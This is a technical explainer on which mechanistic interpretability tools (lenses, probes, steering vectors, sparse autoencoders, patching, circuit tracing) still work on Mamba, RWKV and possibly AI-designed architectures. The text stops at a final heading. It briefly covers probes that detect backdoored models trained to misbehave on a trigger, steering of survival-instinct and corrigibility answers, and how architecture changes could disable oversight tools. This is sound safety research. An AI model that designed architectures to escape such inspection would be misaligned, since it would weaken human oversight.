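# Whether interpretability tools built for transformers would work on AI-designed architectures

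## The parts of a transformer and the tools that depend on them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it, and not only its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its architecture is the designer's fixed plan for which operations follow which. The operations use many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Nearly all well-known language models share one basic architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods mostly on transformers that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

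That history matters more now that language-model agents also design architectures, because an automated search for a better model can remove the parts that the tools depend on.

### One token through one layer

If the word "Barack" in a sentence is a single token, the model first converts it into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

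*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this picture its usual form. It describes the stream as a channel through which the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Because the layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. An analyst can therefore subtract one layer's contribution and know exactly what the next layer would have received without it. An analyst can also multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one to measure directly how much the later layer reads of what the early one wrote.

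Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that run side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The trained matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from a position and how it writes the copy into the stream at position $i$. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ set how much the head copies from each position. To compute them, the head turns $x_i$ into a short vector called a query and each $x_j$ into one called a key. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the head's width, and applies the softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one.

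An attention head uses different matrices to determine which tokens it reads from and what information it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues consider this separation important. Printing the attention weights $a_{ij}$ for a sentence shows which tokens the head read from. In small models with no MLP layers, the same researchers found what they named induction heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B and copies the token after it, so the model predicts C. These heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because the mechanism needs one head to mark each token with its predecessor and a head in a later layer to search for that mark.

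The other half of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position by itself:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the stream to a longer row of numbers, typically four times as long. The function $g$ then acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, it replaces negative numbers with zero. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for a value that has passed through such a function. Researchers often read the formula as a memory in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector, one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the stream.

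$g$ acts on one number at a time, which matters a great deal for interpretability. Without $g$, someone could rotate the wide row of numbers in any direction and build the opposite rotation into $W_{\text{out}}$ without changing the output, so no single entry in the row could mean anything in particular. With $g$, the rotation no longer cancels, so the individual neurons form a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes worth examining one by one. The residual stream has no privileged basis, at least in theory, because rotating every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

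After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the matrix is linear, the scores come apart into a sum as well:

$$\text{logits} = W_U x^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,\text{head} + \sum_{\text{layers}} W_U\,\text{MLP},$$

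where $x^{0}$ is the token's original vector. An analyst can thus say how much each head and each MLP layer added to the score of "Obama" after "Barack". The leading term is what a transformer with no layers at all would compute, and such a model can do no better than learn which token tends to follow which. "Barack" followed by "Obama" is the example that Elhage and colleagues give of something this direct path can supply.

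Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream itself. The sum therefore holds only if the analyst treats that factor as a constant for the given input. Most accounts make this small simplification without discussing it further.

The stream can be split by source, but its contents are still hard to read. A single MLP layer often has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework* calculates that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, so their signals have to overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features (directions that stand for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role) than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis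 useful but unproven for large language models.

### The tools

The **logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In one example from the 2026 survey, a twelve-layer model reads A B C A B, and C enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the end. The method works only to the extent that the middle layers write in the format used at the output, which they often don't. The **tuned lens** corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Because of this training, the correction can skip over intermediate steps and show the final answer early. The newer Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer would alter the last layer on average, and uses that average to decode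 the stream.

A **probe** is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. That is enough for some purposes. In a 2024 experiment described in the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and used simple probes to identify the inputs that set off this hidden behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups, even though the examples used to define them contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

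A **steering vector** is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. A common way to compute one is to take the average activations on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. Adding this vector can make the model refuse more often, and removing it can make the model refuse less often. Steering gives causal evidence that the direction affects behavior, though a vector that works on one kind of input can fail on another.

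A **sparse autoencoder** tries to separate what overlaps in the stream. This small, separate network learns a dictionary with several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then try to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Many directions are easier to name than single neurons, but some have no effect on what the model does.

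In **activation patching**, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For example, if the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but switches to "Rome" when given a value from its run on "The capital of Italy is", then that value carried information about the country. Path patching tests the connection between two components by replacing only what one passes to the other.

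A **circuit** is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as the pair of attention heads behind induction. Researchers used to find circuits by hand. Automated methods now test each connection in turn, or estimate the importance of all connections together from two forward passes and one backward pass. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. The most detailed variant, circuit tracing, replaces the MLP layers with a trained stand-in whose units are easier to name, then graphs how those units affect one another on a single prompt. It keeps the model's attention and residual stream, and holds the attention weights fixed while it computes the graph. Training the stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time.

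### What each tool requires

Each tool's formula shows the least that a model must have before anyone can run the tool at all.

| Tool | Structure it needs | What the structure is for |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Additive residual stream | The output matrix must fit a vector from any layer |
| Tuned lens | Additive residual stream, more loosely | A trained map absorbs differences of format between layers |
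| Probe | Activations that can be read | The classifier takes them as input |
| Steering vector | Activations that can be read and changed | The direction comes from some runs and goes into others |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations that can be read, and replaced for causal tests | The dictionary learns from a large sample of them |
| Reading single neurons | Neurons with an elementwise nonlinearity | Without it, no axis differs from any other |
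| Reading attention patterns | Explicit attention weights | They are the thing on display |
| Activation patching | Activations that can be read and replaced | A value from one run goes into another |
| Path patching between heads and MLP layers | Additive residual stream | One component's share of a later input must be separable from the rest |
| Circuit tracing | Additive residual stream, explicit attention weights and MLP layers | The method replaces the MLP layers, fixes the attention weights and follows the sum |

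If the table is right, probes, steering and activation patching should still work after almost any redesign, and circuit tracing should be the first to stop working. Mamba-type models, for instance, have no attention weights to display or hold fixed.

The general idea of a circuit depends less on a network's architecture than the transformer version does. Circuit research began on a convolutional network for recognising images, which had neither attention heads nor tokens. Any network has components and connections that researchers can cut, though transformers provide a convenient way to cut them.

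Even when a model meets a tool's requirements, the tool may not give a clear result. Many current transformers replace the MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router picks a few for each token. Activation patching still runs on these models, but a patch at one layer can change which experts the routers pick in later layers. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the new experts.

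### Understanding the architecture and understanding the weights

"We don't understand how it works", said of a neural network, can mean that we don't understand the architecture, or that we understand the architecture completely but not the weights. These two meanings are easy to confuse.

Transformers are a clear example of a readable architecture. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a post from February 2026, presents a single 200-line file of plain Python that trains and runs a small GPT-2-style language model with no outside software. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes of what larger systems add. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, the model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream 16 numbers wide and 4,192 weights. It learns from 32,000 names, letter by letter. Over 1,000 training steps, its average error falls from about 3.3, the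 level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37.

The 200 lines of the program do not change during those steps. Whatever the model has learned about names is in the 4,192 numbers, so even someone who had memorized the program could not use it to explain why the trained model rates one letter as more likely than another. Larger models have billions of such numbers.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer executes, and the architecture to the virtual machine that the program runs on. Understanding the machine is necessary for reading the program, but it isn't enough to know what the program does. Ordinary software is compiled from source code that a programmer wrote, but training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, as the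 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains.

A transformer's weights can also become easier or harder to interpret without any change to the architecture. Gao and colleagues, whose 2026 work the survey reviews, trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. The circuits in these models were much smaller than in ordinary transformers, and switching parts off confirmed that the circuits were responsible for the models' behavior. The models were also less capable for their size and cost far more to train. Still, the result shows that opacity is not simply a property of the transformer architecture.

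Interpretability tools are meant to explain what a model's weights have learned in training, but most of them rely on some feature of the architecture. A new architecture can therefore stop some tools from working even when its code is easy to understand. For example, an AI might propose an architecture as short and readable as microgpt, but with no attention weights and no single residual stream to which every layer adds its output. People would understand the architecture but lose some of their tools for interpreting the weights. Another architecture might keep every structure in the table, yet training could produce weights that the tools can measure but nobody can interpret. Whether today's tools would work on AI-designed architectures therefore depends on which of the required structures those architectures keep, and on how much of a model's behaviour people can explain with the tools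 that still work.

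## Lenses, probes and steering in recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are language models without attention heads. Each layer carries forward a fixed-size memory, called its recurrent state, and updates it at every token instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. Like transformers, both models have a residual stream. If the lenses depend only on the residual stream, they should work on these models with little change, and so should probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

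Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first direct test of this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, which a conference published a year later as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (RNN stands for recurrent neural network.) For steering, they paired each recurrent model with a transformer of similar size, comparing Mamba (2.8 billion weights) with BTLM-3B and RWKV-v5 (7 billion) with Llama-2-7B. The Mamba pair is the cleaner comparison because both models trained on the same dataset before Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same chats.

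### Decoding predictions from the stream

A layer in any of these models changes the stream by addition:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. Repeating the step up to the last layer, $L$, gives the output scores in terms of the stream at any earlier depth:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\!\left(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\right).$$

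Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens drops the sum and keeps the rest:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $F$ can be anything, such as attention followed by an MLP or a Mamba block, as long as the layer adds its output to the stream. The layer must also normalise its input rather than the stream after the addition. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition, so its stream is not a plain sum, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the lens makes sense for that design. Almost all recent transformers normalise the input instead, as do Mamba and RWKV.

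The tuned lens applies a trained affine map to the hidden state before the logit lens, giving $\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$. Paulo and colleagues trained such lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for an earlier version of RWKV. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning its predictions fit the actual next tokens better. Its perplexity also fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

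In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens showed the word that the model had just read. The Mamba models in the study have tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns tokens into vectors and turns vectors into scores. Before the first layer adds anything, the stream is just the current token's vector, $e_i$. Apart from the rescaling, the lens then scores each candidate token $j$ by the dot product $e_j \cdot e_i$, which tends to be highest when $j$ is the current token. In a small Mamba with 130 million weights, even the tuned lens returned the input words in the early layers and the upcoming words only in later layers.

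The logit lens had much higher perplexity on Mamba than on RWKV in early layers, although the two were similar in later layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so in early layers the lens tends to predict the input token again, and text rarely repeats a token straight away. Transformers can share this matrix too, so the problem isn't specific to recurrent models.

### Probing models that answer wrongly

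A probe is most useful when a model's activations contain something that its output does not. To test this, Paulo and colleagues repeated an experiment that Mallen and Belrose had designed for transformers. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba and eleven of BTLM, each on a different kind of two-way question. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained linear probes on the stream using only easy questions with Alice, then applied them to hard questions with Bob.

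The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Every probe trained this way averaged above 0.7 on Mamba across the eleven tasks. The best method took the difference between the mean activations for the two answers and reached 0.78, compared with 0.75 on BTLM. Mamba's activations contained information about the right answer even when its output was wrong.

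The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. The difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but 0.49 on modular addition and 0.52 on squaring. It did little better on those two tasks with BTLM (0.55 and 0.54), so recurrence is probably not the cause. On modular addition, there may have been little for the probe to detect, as Mamba's own answers scored only 0.59 on the hard questions with Alice in the prompt.

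In a related test, the researchers combined the probe outputs from all layers and flagged prompts whose pattern looked unusual compared with the easy Alice questions. This detector distinguished Bob prompts from Alice prompts slightly less well in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

### Steering the stream and steering the state

For steering, Paulo and colleagues used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including corrigibility, sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They computed each layer's steering vector as a difference of averages, taken from the stream at the position of the answer letter, and added it with a multiplier that was usually between −3 and 3. The largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15 in the probability of a survival-instinct answer, and the largest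 in BTLM was about 0.2, for hallucination. Both figures come from the most responsive layer, so they overstate the typical effect. Steering did little or nothing to sycophancy and refusal in either model, which suggests that the weak results on those two behaviours don't come from Mamba's architecture. The two larger models, RWKV and Llama 2, differed more from each other. Steering shifted RWKV's answers less than Llama 2's on some behaviours, but in a consistent direction, while the shift in Llama 2 sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew.

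Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state, and Paulo and colleagues introduced state steering, the one new tool in their study, to do this. It applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state and adds the result there. In Mamba, this changes both the main state in each block and a small buffer for a convolution that mixes the last few tokens.

State steering worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the stream together usually moved behaviour slightly more than steering either alone, but always less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly weakened the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the two interventions overlap. The stream feeds the state, so adding a vector to the stream already changes what the layer stores, and steering the state directly partly repeats that change.

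Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token while the model generates. In free writing with RWKV, the researchers changed the state only once, at the last token before the reply, and the effect lasted. When they added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", the model wrote a requested story about dogs in French. When they steered too strongly towards the style of a text message, the whole story was "U ok?" These single examples show that the method can work, but not how often.

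Lenses can also work well on the recurrent state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted the Jacobian lens to both the residual stream and the recurrent state in three generations of Mamba. They gave the models tasks with a known intermediate concept, such as a country that a question implies but does not name, and scored how highly each lens ranked that concept on a scale from 0 to 1. In Mamba-2, the lens on the state outscored the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on the stream in all six kinds of task. It scored 0.795 on arithmetic with several operations, against 0.460 for the Jacobian lens on the stream, but only 0.101 on poetry.

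Combining the two readouts beat the Jacobian lens on the stream alone in at least five of the six kinds of task for every Mamba model tested. This doesn't seem to be because the state contains far more numbers than the stream, which could raise a lens's score by chance. On multi-step questions in Mamba-2, the combined readout scored 0.679, but only 0.431 when Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates. A lens on Mamba's stream therefore works, but misses some of the concepts the model represents.

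Their steering results were more mixed. Editing the state alone could make a model name a chosen concept. Replacing an implied Brazil with Mexico in a question about language should have changed the answer to "Spanish", but such edits often made the model output the new concept instead of the answer that followed from it. In Mamba-3, editing the stream as well as the state sometimes spoiled a change that had worked in the state alone, which fits the earlier finding that the two kinds of steering interfere with each other.

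### Sparse autoencoders on state-space models

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on Mamba's stream the same way they would on a transformer's. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features on each layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

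The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 for a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The result also held for RWKV. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8.

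A later comparison reports even stronger agreement, but on weaker evidence. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) describes 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M as aligned with a feature in Pythia-70M. It scores each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a cut-off they chose after seeing that the best matches ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even in the closest pair, both features were active on only about 41% of the tokens that activated either one. The study has no baseline of random pairs, and such a narrow range across 12,288 features may reflect the method more than the models. The researchers also met a practical obstacle, because they could download a ready-made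 autoencoder for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba after finding no robust public one for its middle layers.

Autoencoders trained on the stream also can't represent what a layer writes to its state. In several recurrent designs, each token's update to the state is a matrix, while the autoencoder's dictionary entries are vectors. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built an autoencoder whose entries are matrices of the same form as these updates. The main test used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer found in some Qwen models. Young replaced one of the model's own updates with a dictionary entry and measured how much the final prediction changed. The entry preserved the prediction better than deleting the update did at 92.4% of the positions tested, and at 88.1% in a small Mamba-2.

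The method is not yet reliable. On a larger Qwen model with four billion weights, the replacement did no better than chance. Young steered the small Qwen model's text by writing chosen directions into its state, but the same procedure had no effect on Mamba-2. Young writes that the Qwen result is, to the author's knowledge, the first reported steering of such a memory, but Paulo and colleagues had steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024.

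### Activation subspace bottlenecks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used steering to improve Mamba's performance. They looked for places where the model forces too much information through too few channels, and then amplified those channels.

The search starts from a way of rewriting a Mamba layer as if it had attention, which gives a number for how much each earlier token influences each later one. Averaging these numbers produces one weight per token, $\tilde w_t$, and the "activation subspace" is the weighted sum of the layer's hidden states:

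$$\sum_t \tilde w_t\, h_t.$$

The term "subspace" is confusing because this sum is a single vector. The study later reports 768 subspaces in Mamba-130M, the same number as the model's width, so each subspace seems to be a single coordinate.

To choose a layer, the researchers decomposed the model's weights into sparsely used parts and computed how evenly each layer relied on them. This measure jumped at layer 20 of 24. Within that layer, they kept the 668 coordinates that varied most across inputs. They take high variance as a sign of sensitivity to Mamba's step size, which controls how strongly a new token updates the state. They then set each coordinate to zero separately. They multiplied a coordinate by five if zeroing it reduced next-token accuracy by more than 2% (435 cases), and by two if zeroing it made little difference (155 cases). They left the rest unchanged.

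Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, with no retraining and no tuning for each task. Some of their other results give reason to doubt that figure. They report a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but their comparison of layers lists 72.5% accuracy on IFEval both for the unmodified model and with layer 20 steered. On the text they used for tuning, the fivefold boost raised accuracy only from 47.0% to 48.5%. In a separate test on the same collection of text, zeroing the sensitive coordinates together raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. Sunku Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer is a fragile bottleneck, which would explain why both amplifying and removing its activity can help. If so, the improvement doesn't establish that they had identified what those coordinates do.

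The same paper compares Mamba's circuits with a transformer's and gives three similarity scores: 0.78 for activations, 0.57 for architecture and 0.23 for function. It also reports that only 5% of features transfer between the two, and concludes that features which look alike often encode different information. This would be an important result, but the appendix with the scores includes no formula for any of them, so a reader cannot tell what a functional similarity of 0.23 means. The study's autoencoders are also unusual because they compress 768 numbers into 230 instead of expanding them into a larger dictionary. This compression makes overlapping features harder to separate.

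The 0.74 correlation from Wang and colleagues is based on when features are active. Two features can be active on the same words but affect the output differently, so the correlation does not settle the matter either way. If the low functional score is confirmed, researchers could not assume that an explanation worked out on a transformer also applies to Mamba. They could still use the same tools, since Paulo and colleagues fitted their lenses, probes and steering vectors to each recurrent model from scratch.

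## Tracing information through a recurrent state

Lenses, probes and steering vectors work on the numbers at a single position. They can show that Mamba holds the name of a country at some token, but not which earlier token it came from. In a transformer, an analyst can find out by printing the attention weights, or by cutting the connection between two tokens to see what changes. Mamba has no such weights, and everything it retains from earlier text is mixed together in the recurrent state. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by rewriting the recurrence so that it looks like attention.

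### The recurrence and its unrolled form

A Mamba layer projects the residual stream onto a wider row of numbers, called channels, and runs a small recurrence on each channel separately. For one channel with input $x_t$ at token $t$, the recurrence is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The state $h_t$ is a short list of numbers. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how strongly the new token enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer computes the output $y_t$ from the state. $A_t$ is diagonal, so each number in the state decays at its own rate and never mixes with the others.

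Older state-space models use the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every token. Mamba computes them from each token, which is why researchers call its recurrence selective. The layer first computes a positive step size. A large step erases much of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step close to zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

Substituting the recurrence into itself, starting from an empty state, turns the output into a weighted sum over all the tokens so far:

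$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\right) B_j .$$

Suppose that the state is a single number, that $B$ and $C$ always equal 1, and that $A_2 = 0.9$ and $A_3 = 0.1$. Then $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = 0.9x_1 + x_2$, and the third output is

$$y_3 = 0.1\,(0.9x_1 + x_2) + x_3 = 0.09x_1 + 0.1x_2 + x_3 .$$

The third token has nearly erased the first two from the state. In this tiny model it could not have erased $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$, because $A_3$ multiplies both. An attention head could keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$, since it computes a separate weight for every earlier token. Real channels have several numbers in their state, which makes it easier to keep one token and drop another.

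*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) calls the weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ hidden attention, in which $C_t$ acts like a query and $B_j$ like a key. The product of the $A$ terms, which has no counterpart in ordinary attention, depends on every token after $j$ up to $t$. Hidden attention also has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not sum to one (in the example they sum to 1.19). In the older models with constant $A$, $B$ and $C$, the weights depend only on the distance between two tokens, so a map of them would look the same for every sentence.

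The rewriting is exact for the recurrence, but it produces far too many maps to read. Each Mamba channel gives one map per input, as an attention head does. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) mentions a Mamba with 370 million weights and 48 layers, each at least 1,024 channels wide, which would produce at least 49,000 maps for a single sentence.

Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over channels and tested the result mainly on image classifiers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They blacked out pixels in the order of relevance given by the maps and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, where a lower area means a better map, the area was 17.3% for Mamba and 20.7% for a transformer. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, where a higher area is better, it was 34.0% for Mamba and 40.8% for the transformer.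 Both differences may arise because the Mamba classifier loses more accuracy when patches are blacked out, and Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to call one model more explainable than another.

### What hidden attention leaves out

The recurrence is only one step in a Mamba layer. First, a short convolution blends each token with up to three tokens before it, so the $x_j$ in the weighted sum is already a mixture of several tokens. A function called SiLU then passes large positive numbers in the blend almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies each output by a gate computed from the current token. A token can therefore have a large hidden attention weight and still contribute almost nothing if the gate is close to zero.

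The same three researchers revised their formula within months. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the token mixing in a whole layer as a product of four matrices:

$$H = W'\,\alpha\, Z\, M .$$

In this product, $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the effect of SiLU, $\alpha$ the hidden attention and $W'$ the gate. On a test of how well a map separates the main object in an image from its background, the full product labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the recurrence alone. Leaving out SiLU made almost no difference (79.3%). Leaving out the convolution but keeping the gate lowered accuracy to 70.0%, which is worse than the recurrence alone. Similar products describe RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent design.

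Pitorro and Treviso wanted to compute a single vector for what each earlier token adds to a layer's output, as analysts can for attention. They couldn't do this exactly because the layer applies the SiLU function after a convolution has added several tokens together, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the separate SiLUs. Their method, LaTIM, approximates the answer by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. The resulting error grew from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2 model's layers to 0.57 in the last third.

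LaTIM's approximation was tested on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should show a diagonal line linking each copied token to its original. On Mamba-2, the best version of LaTIM matched this pattern with an average precision of 0.86, against 0.49 for the original hidden attention method.

They also deleted SiLU from this point in a pretrained Mamba-2 and trained the model further. The error fell to zero, and the model's translation score was 83.3, compared with 83.6 for a copy that kept SiLU and had the same extra training. This small change to the architecture made an exact decomposition possible with almost no loss in quality, at least on this task.

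### Why ordinary relevance propagation failed

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a model to divide its output score among the input tokens. Each layer should pass back as much relevance as it receives, a rule known as conservation. The simplest version multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that this version violates conservation in a Mamba layer's gate, SiLU activation and recurrence.

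The gate is the easiest case to follow because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same input. If one is $2x$ and the other is $3x$, the output is $6x^2$ and its gradient is $12x$. Gradient times input is then $12x^2$, twice the output. Treating half of the product as a constant reduces the gradient to $6x$, so gradient times input equals the output, $6x^2$.

SiLU computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient also counts the change in $\sigma(x)$, so the credit assigned to the inputs no longer adds up to the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore hold $\sigma(x)$ constant. In the recurrence, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, which control forgetting, writing and reading, all depend on the token. The gradient therefore credits a token both for what it wrote to the state and for how it changed these three terms. The remedy is again to hold them fixed,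 at their values for the given input. Circuit tracing similarly holds a transformer's attention weights fixed.

With these changes, the method still needs only one forward and one backward pass. The researchers tested it by removing parts of an input in order of relevance, then in reverse order, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's output. On an image classifier, MambaLRP scored 4.72. The attribution method built on hidden attention scored 2.68, and plain gradient times input scored −0.02, no better than a random order. MambaLRP also did best on all four text datasets they tested. Most of the gain came from correcting the recurrence. The image score fell to 0.14 without that correction, but only to 4.02 without the gate correction.

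Later comparisons were less favourable to MambaLRP. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying test on Mamba-1, it scored 0.40 for picking out the right tokens, while hidden attention scored 0.84 and guessing would score 0.5. On matching German words to their English translations, MambaLRP made fewer errors than LaTIM when both methods combined all layers (0.50 against 0.68 for a small Mamba-1), but LaTIM's best single layer did slightly better than either (0.46). These tests assume that a model which copies or translates correctly relies on the words a person would point to. If the model relies on other words, a faithful method will score badly.

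### Finding and editing facts

Attribution methods show which words mattered, while activation patching is used to find where in the network a fact comes from. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied activation patching to a Mamba with 2.8 billion weights and a Pythia transformer of the same size. They replaced the subject of a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" with Pelé, then restored activations from the original prompt to find which ones brought back "basketball".

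Patching needed little change, and its main result was the same as in transformers. Across 400 facts, activations mattered at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

The individual components matched those of a transformer less well. In a transformer, the MLP layers have their effect at the subject and the attention layers at the end of the prompt. Like attention, the output of Mamba's recurrence mattered at the end of the prompt. But Sharma and colleagues found no component with a strong effect only at the subject, so it was unclear which weights hold the facts.

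The answer matters for editing. A method called ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a fact in a transformer by altering one matrix in an MLP layer. It treats the matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key, and adds a simple matrix $\Delta$, built from just two vectors, so that

$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_* .$$

The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject. ROME uses gradient descent to find the value $v_*$, an output that leads the model to the new answer. One such edit would make the model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron.

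Because Mamba has no MLP layers, the researchers tested ROME with 2,000 facts on three other matrices in each layer: the one that feeds the convolution and recurrence, the one that feeds the gate, and the one that produces the layer's output. In a range of early and middle layers, edits to any of the three could change the answer, hold up when the question was reworded, and leave similar facts alone. The output matrix gave the best results overall. Edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, although the gate had looked like the natural counterpart of an MLP because its signal bypasses the recurrence.

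Mamba and Pythia were also similar in how simply they retrieve facts. For 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba, and 11 in Pythia, a single linear map could replace the model's retrieval and give the right answer more than half the time. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from the task. A model that reads in order can't identify a subject until it reaches the end of the subject's name, so it can't begin retrieval before then, whatever its architecture. They expect future models that read this way to show the same pattern. Two architectures are weak evidence for such a broad prediction, but researchers can test it on any new design.

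### Cutting one token off from another

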